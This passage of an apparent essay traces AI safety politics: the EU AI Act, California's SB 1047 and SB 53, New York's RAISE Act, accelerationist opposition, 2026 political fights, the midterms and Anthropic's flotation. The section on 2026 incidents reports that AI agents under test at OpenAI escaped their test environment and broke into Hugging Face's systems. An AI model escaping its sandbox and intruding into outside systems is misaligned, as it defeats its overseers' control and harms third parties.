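The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Future of Life Institute got binding rules and an AI Office, but companies do most of the assessment themselves, and the office is part of the Commission. Google failed to keep computing power out of the law but did get a voluntary code, which companies can use to show compliance. The duties it covers are still binding.

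The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and "alignment with human intent", and adds the risk of models copying themselves. The phrase was evidently copied from the declaration, so the researchers' vocabulary for losing control entered law through a diplomatic statement. This does not prove that the Future of Life Institute supplied the wording.

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic analysis, describes these rules as a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, but questions how enforceable and democratically legitimate they are. Lobbyists were still interested in enforcement more than two years after the deal. In April 2026, Uuk advised the Commission on behalf of the Future of Life Institute on how to examine models and punish companies (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement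 Proceedings*, 2026).

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had three main sponsors, which in California are the groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, which had begun as a student campaign against biased algorithms in the courts, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigned against concentrated economic power. Effective altruist money and ideas were important to the bill, but the alliance behind it was broader than the movement.

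The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some modified versions that cost more than $10 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill focused on harms such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and a public computing service for researchers.

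The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Some critics feared that its shutdown duty would threaten open models, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener responded by limiting the duty to models still under the developer's control. But a developer might still have been liable if it had failed to take reasonable care and somebody used a copy to cause a disaster, so small companies worried that Meta would stop giving its models away.

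Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. Anthropic at first asked for changes, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said the bill might give the public a "false sense of security" by ignoring smaller models that could be just as dangerous. He also said it was too strict because it applied to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom was criticising the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The two objections are hard to reconcile because the first would require a wider law and the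 second a narrower one, although a law based on how people use a model might address both.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. That is reasonable, but the developers hold much of this evidence, and the bill was partly meant to make them produce it. He had economic reasons for caution as well, and he began his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for protecting the state's position.

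Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve. Even the Chamber of Commerce called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". In 2016 officials had considered such dangers too distant to affect current policy, but Newsom was arguing about which law to pass.

### What the laws of 2025 left out

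After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help California develop "workable guardrails". They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report in June 2025 recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener drafted a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

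In June, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. As passed, the bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 |
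|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No, dropped in negotiations |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |

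The laws' supporters had given up on letting the state stop a dangerous release. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety plans and follow them, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions training a model. A company can also comply by writing a weak plan and following it. But journalists and competitors can compare the plans, and a company that publishes a strong one can no longer quietly ignore it. Anthropic, which had already published a similar policy, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

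### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and of Andreessen Horowitz, became the best-known opponent of such laws. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI would improve medicine, education and almost everything else people use intelligence for. He called the fear of extinction a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and has no more reason to kill people than a toaster. He also thought that restricting American companies would help China dominate AI.

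Andreessen borrowed a theory of regulation from the history of Prohibition, in which "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was evil, and "bootleggers" supported it because it let them sell illegal drink at high prices. He cast worried researchers as the Baptists and AI executives who wanted licences as the bootleggers, though he suspected that some of the researchers were also earning a living from their beliefs. Some of effective altruism's left-wing critics had made the same argument about regulatory capture. It also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invested in Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller AI companies and stood to gain from light regulation.

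In October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would cause deaths. His argument uses the same arithmetic as effective altruism. Suppose AI will soon save a million lives a year, so that a six-month delay would lead to 500,000 deaths. If the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. If it lowered the risk by one in 100,000, it would save only 80,000, and Andreessen would be right. Neither side could measure how much a delay would lower the risk.

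His claim about toasters is the weakest part of his case, because Bostrom's argument is about goals, not life. Thorstad has a better objection. He argues that power may be useful for almost any goal, but that an agent with several goals will not necessarily seek power by any means. Money would help him do many things he wants to do, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that machines would care so little about everything else that they would disempower everyone.

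Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that modern systems understand instructions better than the bottle factory in Wiener's example. But a good answer in conversation doesn't guarantee that a more powerful system will act accordingly when unsupervised. Thorstad cites SB 1047 and Sunak's summit as examples of policy interest that needs a stronger argument behind it. A law requiring companies to test their models could help settle the question.

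### Rival political committees

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, whom the OpenAI board had removed as chairman in 2023. It announced pledges of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national regulation and oppose those who wanted stricter state laws. The pledged sum was about 35 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for its first class of Washington fellows. In November the network named Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

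The industry's allies had already failed to get Congress to block state laws. In spring 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the alliance against it as "almost impossibly broad", including child safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists. Few people in these groups had any interest in longtermism. They disliked the technology industry for their own reasons, and safety advocates won by joining them.

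Leicht thinks this success had a drawback. The alliance is good at blocking bills but would find it hard to support a compromise, because most of its members would never let Congress override state laws in exchange for rules that cover only the most powerful models. An organisation that cares mainly about catastrophe might want that bargain. He also complains that safety donors have only a few established political groups to choose from, so one group's tactical decisions can commit much of the field to the same approach.

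One of those groups was Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Leicht connects with Public First, a rival political network. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched Public First in November 2025 and hoped to raise $50 million, half of what their opponents had announced. Anthropic began funding this side in 2026. Some of the money is hard to trace because political committees must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but associated non-profits often don't have to.

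The movement's fellowships, its older way of gaining influence, were also attracting more scrutiny, and opponents now treated a fellow's connection with effective altruism as something to expose. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, which had already investigated the Horizon fellows in government, published an investigation of a journalism fellowship financed by technology donors.

### The official turn of 2025

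President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review the policies made under it and remove any that hindered American dominance in AI. He appointed David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to lead his AI policy. That October Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, which was similar to Andreessen's argument about bootleggers.

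In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Bengio's scientific report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was ready, but the hosts gave more attention to investment, jobs and AI for the public good. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and Britain did not, and a British spokesperson said the statement failed to deal adequately with national security and global governance.

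Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers ended its work on bias and emphasised crime, cyberattacks and weapons, but the institute kept most of its staff and continued to study whether people could lose control of advanced systems. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials who disliked the word "safety" still found some of the work useful. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July, gave the center the job of testing powerful models for threats to national security and called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

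The movement's influence was least durable where it depended on friendly officials. Trump could cancel Biden's reporting requirement on his own because Congress had never enacted it. In 2025 he also allowed Nvidia to resume some chip sales to China, weakening the export controls that former CSET staff had helped to design. By contrast, the European rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duty to assess systemic risks from the largest models.

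The American state laws were less secure. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He would need judges to strike down SB 53 and the RAISE Act or Congress to override them, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously five months earlier.

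## Incidents, public alarm and the White House campaign in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the distributor of open models. Within two months, members of Congress introduced bills, AI lab employees asked for a slowdown, and the heads of several leading AI companies said they agreed. President Trump called the alarm a hoax, and his officials blamed effective altruism for it. Trump's allies were still attacking the movement in December, after Democrats had won control of Congress and a record share sale had valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

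### From the first bills to the White House accord

On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the California congressman Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and wrote that the danger of the most advanced models "is no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from the same state, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act that day. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. A month later METR (the former ARC Evals) and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the intrusion. These dates come from The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel helped to found, which regards the whole sequence as an organised campaign.

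On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the Spanish version of an article for Project Syndicate, Singer recalls Coxon saying that the company's own researchers thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described the benefits and dangers of AI and called for slower development to give people time to learn how to control it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed with him.

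On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council. According to Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE, both men said no state or company could manage the risks alone and supported international safeguards. Six days later Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

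### The administration's attacks

Trump had begun the month's attacks on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he told a conference of technology executives by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes another post, in which he called people warning about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that the public would soon find out who they worked for.

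The Pentagon blamed effective altruism. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the philosophy "defective altruism" and, according to Nolan and Forlini, accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

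That last complaint has little to do with extinction. Singer points out that in February Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon therefore had its own dispute with the company seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown.

David Sacks, who had led Trump's AI policy, said that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" of former Biden officials and organisations linked to effective altruism wanted rules that would hold America back. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and with competition from open-source AI.

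Sacks had once been more moderate than Trump. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was exaggerating them. In August 2026 he opposed a proposed body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected the wait for testing to slow American companies until China overtook them. That objection, unlike Trump's claim that "the whole thing is a hoax", is compatible with taking the danger seriously.

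*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 24 September 2026) gave details of a memo against effective altruism. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, but the memo circulated there and journalists have often called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for the welfare of farmed shrimp. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. It names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections "the Anthropic knot".

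Some of those connections are real. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. But neither she nor Dario Amodei founded the movement, and both say they do not belong to it. One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Dario Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". An official gave a less ideological reason for having kept him away from the president: "Dario's a little too weird".

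That weekend Trump invited Amodei to dinner. According to Ya Libnan's *AI’s man of the moment* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, some of Amodei's critics disparaged him to the president a few hours before the dinner, but it went ahead. Two days after the weekend, Trump signed the accord with Anthropic and the other companies.

The attacks resumed within a week. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei in October accusing him of an "alarmist approach". Trump's officials had therefore not settled on a policy towards Anthropic, although attacking the movement remained popular among his allies.

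### Was the alarm coordinated?

The Stanford Review claims that effective altruists had planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they exploited the intrusion, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to do it. Much of its evidence is about people's jobs, donors and acquaintances.

Some of this matches other records. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' letter, which acknowledged their support. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, had sponsored SB 1047 in California, and takes money from the Future of Life Institute. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, and Coefficient Giving has funded Redwood. According to the *Review*, METR's founder started a student effective altruism society in 2015, and Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016.

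Other descriptions are wrong or misleading:

- The *Review* writes that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of five founders, and Max Tegmark has been its public leader.
- It calls Jason Crawford, whose institute once employed Hedley's colleague Steven Adler, an effective altruist. Crawford is much better known as an advocate of technological progress.
- It connects Hedley with Bankman-Fried through a $17.9 million grant to Longview Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022, and by the *Review*'s own account Hedley worked at Longview from 2024.
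- It notes that Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic. American law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so the money presumably came from employees or a political committee.

Connections like these would be weak evidence of a plan even if every description were accurate. For most of the past decade, few organisations employed people to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and most of those organisations had the same few donors. An investigator would therefore find similar connections whether the groups had planned their response together or reacted separately to the same news. The *Review* also counts accounts on the movement's online forum as evidence and reports whom one researcher used to date.

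The *Review*'s best evidence is about Coxon's publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon. The people who shared it may have known about it in advance, but they could also have read the interview and looked for the thread. In a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) adds that a communications firm that had worked with prominent critics of AI was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day.

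Coxon evidently prepared his announcement, probably with help, as employees who resign in protest often do because they want to be heard. This does not show that anyone planned the summer's events together. Nobody claims that effective altruists caused the intrusion, and the FRONTIER Act already existed when Obernolte amended it. Coxon accused Anthropic, the supposed centre of the network, of endangering everyone. Altman and Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, are his commercial rivals and not effective altruists.

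A shared plan, a donor's instructions or messages between the organisers would be much stronger evidence, and the *Review* produced none. It ends by raising the question of the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be.

Officials with no known connection to the movement also acted. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi is sympathetic to AI safety, notes that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The federal investigation was under way while the president was calling the danger a hoax.

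### What persuaded lawmakers

In his press release for the AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu cited the intrusion into Hugging Face as his reason for the bill. OpenAI had confirmed the intrusion only two days before. This may not have been his real motive, but the timing fits his explanation, and he is unlikely to have needed a donor to tell him about the incident.

Other accounts are second-hand. According to Mowshowitz, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. If that is right, a rationalist writer clearly influenced a congressman, but through a book that anyone could buy rather than the secret campaign Sacks described.

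Soares told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get legislators' attention. After Coxon resigned, he said, others joined a meeting he had arranged with one representative, and about six asked him questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares has campaigned for years to be asked such questions, so he may have made the meeting sound more dramatic than it was.

A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on "rogue AI". An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought every senator present knew the details of the intrusion and wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. Another argued that China would never tolerate uncontrollable machines either, so the two countries were not really in a race.

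Senators wanted a hearing that autumn because of the incidents, and the movement's years of grants help to explain whom they could invite. Three of the five witnesses, METR's president, the head of Apollo Research and Kokotajlo, came from a small field whose members share many assumptions. The other two were a cybersecurity expert and a lawyer.

### What the polls measured

Much of the public was already uneasy. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. The poll came four months before the intrusion and six months before Coxon's thread, so a campaign that started in July cannot have caused the result.

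In a September Politico poll reported by Nolan and Forlini, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. So whatever its origin, fear of extinction was no longer confined to an elite.

People who tell a pollster that a risk is moderate may not vote on it. Shor found that AI had gained as much prominence in one week of September as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Eighty per cent of respondents expected widespread job losses within ten years, more than expected a threat to survival. Nolan and Forlini suggest that the administration's attacks may have backfired, since concern seemed to grow after the attacks began. But one poll can't separate the effect of the attacks from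 that of the resignation and the essay, which came just before them.

### The movement's reply

AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement's leaders chose to explain themselves instead of keeping quiet. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith. He accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said global health had received much more money for many years, which is consistent with Coefficient Giving's large payments for malaria nets. The New York conference in mid-October was well attended, and Robinson thought the movement was recovering from the FTX scandal.

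Effective altruism has no official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers this an advantage, even though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He also told AFP that the movement was now large enough to be "really influencing the world". Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously. The movement's supporters had reason to exaggerate its importance in order to claim credit, as did Trump's allies in order to assign blame.

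Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. In reply to the memo, he cited GiveWell, which says that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends and that it expects this money to save over 340,000 lives. He also cited the movement's 2024 survey as evidence that its members care more about present suffering than about the far future. He thought the memo exaggerated his importance and brought up his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement.

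He denied ever having been an AI "doomer" and said he had often argued that some effective altruists paid too much attention to extinction. But he no longer considered controlling AI a question for the distant future, because AI could do enormous harm without killing everyone. He was most alarmed that Trump had made AI safety, like climate change, a partisan issue, which would make it harder for countries to cooperate.

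### Criticism from the left and from The Economist

The New Republic criticized both sides of the quarrel. It argued that effective altruism gives the rich a "moral permission structure", because someone who intends to give a fortune away can present making it as a good deed. Bankman-Fried had admitted something like this to a journalist after FTX collapsed. The magazine also argued that the movement encourages people to defer to a chosen elite and tolerate concentrated power, although it acknowledged that many members are more humble and fund worthwhile projects.

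The magazine's main example is a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work. By its account, the same money could buy malaria nets that save as many as eight lives, so a strict effective altruist might call the charity harmful. Eight is a generous figure, since at GiveWell's estimate of about $4,100 per death averted in the Congo, $10,000 would save two or three people. The magazine is still right that the comparison is uncomfortable. But anyone with a limited budget has to neglect something, including a donor who chooses the former prisoners without calculating what else the money could do.

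This criticism helps explain why the movement appealed to billionaires, but it is less useful for explaining the alarm of 2026. Coxon had quit one of the world's most valuable companies, and most of the people who told pollsters they were worried had no fortune to justify.

In the editorial that the Hindustan Times republished, *The Economist* credited effective altruists with predicting how quickly AI would advance and said that many recent incidents resembled scenarios they had blogged about years earlier. It thought Trump's officials were attacking effective altruists because that was easier than answering their argument.

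The magazine nevertheless called the movement dangerous. Like earlier critics of longtermism, it was skeptical of arithmetic about trillions of future people, and it warned that people who believe they act for all humanity may stop caring about the rights and opinions of those around them. Its most practical concern was that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. It observed that a small group of people could pursue a single mistaken goal, just as they warn a machine might.

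Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir, made a harsher version of this complaint on X. According to Yáñez-Richards, he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism on the grounds that in both, an enlightened few claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that they must restrain everybody else. Kenan Malik had made a similar objection from the left in 2024. The objection has some force against people who want to build AI themselves while keeping it from others, but less against those who asked Congress to pass a law, since voters can remove legislators.

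### The midterm elections

Voters went to the polls on 3 November. Two networks of political committees had spent the year fighting over AI, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light national regulation |
| Best-known backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
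| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future had the better record, but many of its candidates held safe seats and had said little about AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of those in competitive races lost. The network and its allies spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. Donalds won, then backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

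Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Representative Valerie Foushee was also one of its main beneficiaries, although her office had published the House Science Committee's complaint about the quality of AI safety research in 2023.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future contributed towards his defeat. The victory cost Leading the Future a planned donation of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled amid protests from OpenAI's employees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that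 the AI committees changed their tactics after a backlash from both parties.

The sums were modest for an American election. Musk alone spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them in important races. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision, though the question did not separate local disputes about land and electricity from other objections to AI. In another, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, but neither result shows that people voted to prevent extinction.

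Not all the winners sounded like allies of the AI safety movement either. Casar promised to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, attacked technology tycoons who "build bunkers" while warning that their own product might end humanity. Voters who feel this way may support tests and audits for AI companies, but they are unlikely to distinguish billionaires who finance AI safety from those who oppose it.

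### Anthropic's flotation

On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued that stake at nearly $150 billion. If they gave 1 per cent of it to political committees, their donations would be almost 13 times what both AI networks spent on the midterms.

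The company's staff also became much richer. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicted that the sale would create thousands of millionaires on paper among current and former employees. The shares reached $115 on the first day but closed at about $97, and nobody yet knows how much of this wealth will last or how much will go to politics.

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even remote risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe. But it undermines the idea that they talked about these risks only to frighten regulators, because they also warned investors whose money they wanted.

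Leicht had foreseen the windfall in July. He thought many of the newly rich would want to improve American AI policy, which he considered erratic, and that their money could help presidential candidates in 2028 develop serious positions on AI safety. But he worried the money would all go to the same few organisations. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had presented a draft bill that would have applied the strictest state rules on advanced AI nationwide, while overriding many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with ads against Trahan that linked the override to school shootings and barely mentioned the draft's safety measures. A donor who wanted to support the draft would have had almost nowhere to give.

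Leicht also warned that large sums of money flowing through a few visible channels would provoke opponents and could make politicians avoid the subject. A week after the flotation, one opponent, Wilcox, called it the culmination of a long campaign to bend the rules in Anthropic's favour and urged the new Congress to resist.

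## Does the origin of the concern count against it?

Critics have traced the fear of AI to billionaires, utopian philosophers and a small group of donors. Even if they are right about its history, the danger could still be real. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim simply because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

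A debunking argument is harder to dismiss. If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that they hold it is not evidence that it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. The elite anxiety account is a debunking argument if powerful people would fear AI however safe it was.

A successful debunking argument removes a reason for belief without showing that the belief is false. It also works only against claims accepted on someone's word, whereas anyone can check Norbert Wiener's reasoning about machines given the wrong purpose without knowing who paid him.

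### What an endorsement is worth

Most officials cannot judge the technical arguments and have to rely on experts. Suppose a legislator starts by giving a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an expert is twice as likely to endorse the warning if the danger is serious as if it is not. One endorsement then doubles the odds. The effect of five endorsements depends on how the experts came by their opinions:

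| How the five experts reached their view | Final odds | Legislator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged the question separately | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| One judged it and the other four copied | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| All would have endorsed it regardless | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A donor can produce a misleading impression of agreement without corrupting anybody. Imagine that 1,000 researchers consider the argument and 50 find it convincing. The donor hires those 50 and helps them meet legislators. They all believed in the danger before anyone paid them, but a legislator who meets only them will not learn that the other 950 were unconvinced. Open Philanthropy's grants probably worked more like this than like bribery. The number of funded think tanks and fellows warning about AI is therefore very weak evidence that the warning is right.

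*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers were asked a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models had learned from much of the same text, presumably including articles about what experts think, so their answers may provide little more evidence than a single answer would.

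### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton has the best claim to independence among the famous scientists who warned about AI risk. Grant funding does not explain his change of mind, which he attributes to how quickly copies of a neural network can share what they learn.

Hinton's reasons deserve more weight than his numbers. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent over the same period. Hinton's wording suggests he was commenting on a figure already in circulation, so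 the two should not count as separate estimates.

Yoshua Bengio also describes his concern as a reaction to progress in his own field. In a TED talk quoted by IBTimes Australia, he said researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, "but it might be just in a few years". He now has closer ties to the network through LawZero, the safety non-profit he launched in 2025, which has received money from the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. That money came two years after he signed the pause letter, so it cannot have caused his change of mind, though it might make it harder for him to reverse it.

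Stuart Russell had closer ties to the movement. He wrote the 2014 article on superintelligent machines with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy later helped fund his research centre at Berkeley. But his interest predates both organisations. In the first edition of his textbook, published in the mid-1990s, he asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded.

None of the three devised the basic argument, which came from Wiener, Good and Bostrom. All three assessed the same argument, so they could have missed the same error. Their agreement is still valuable, especially as two of them had no obvious reason to want the argument to be right.

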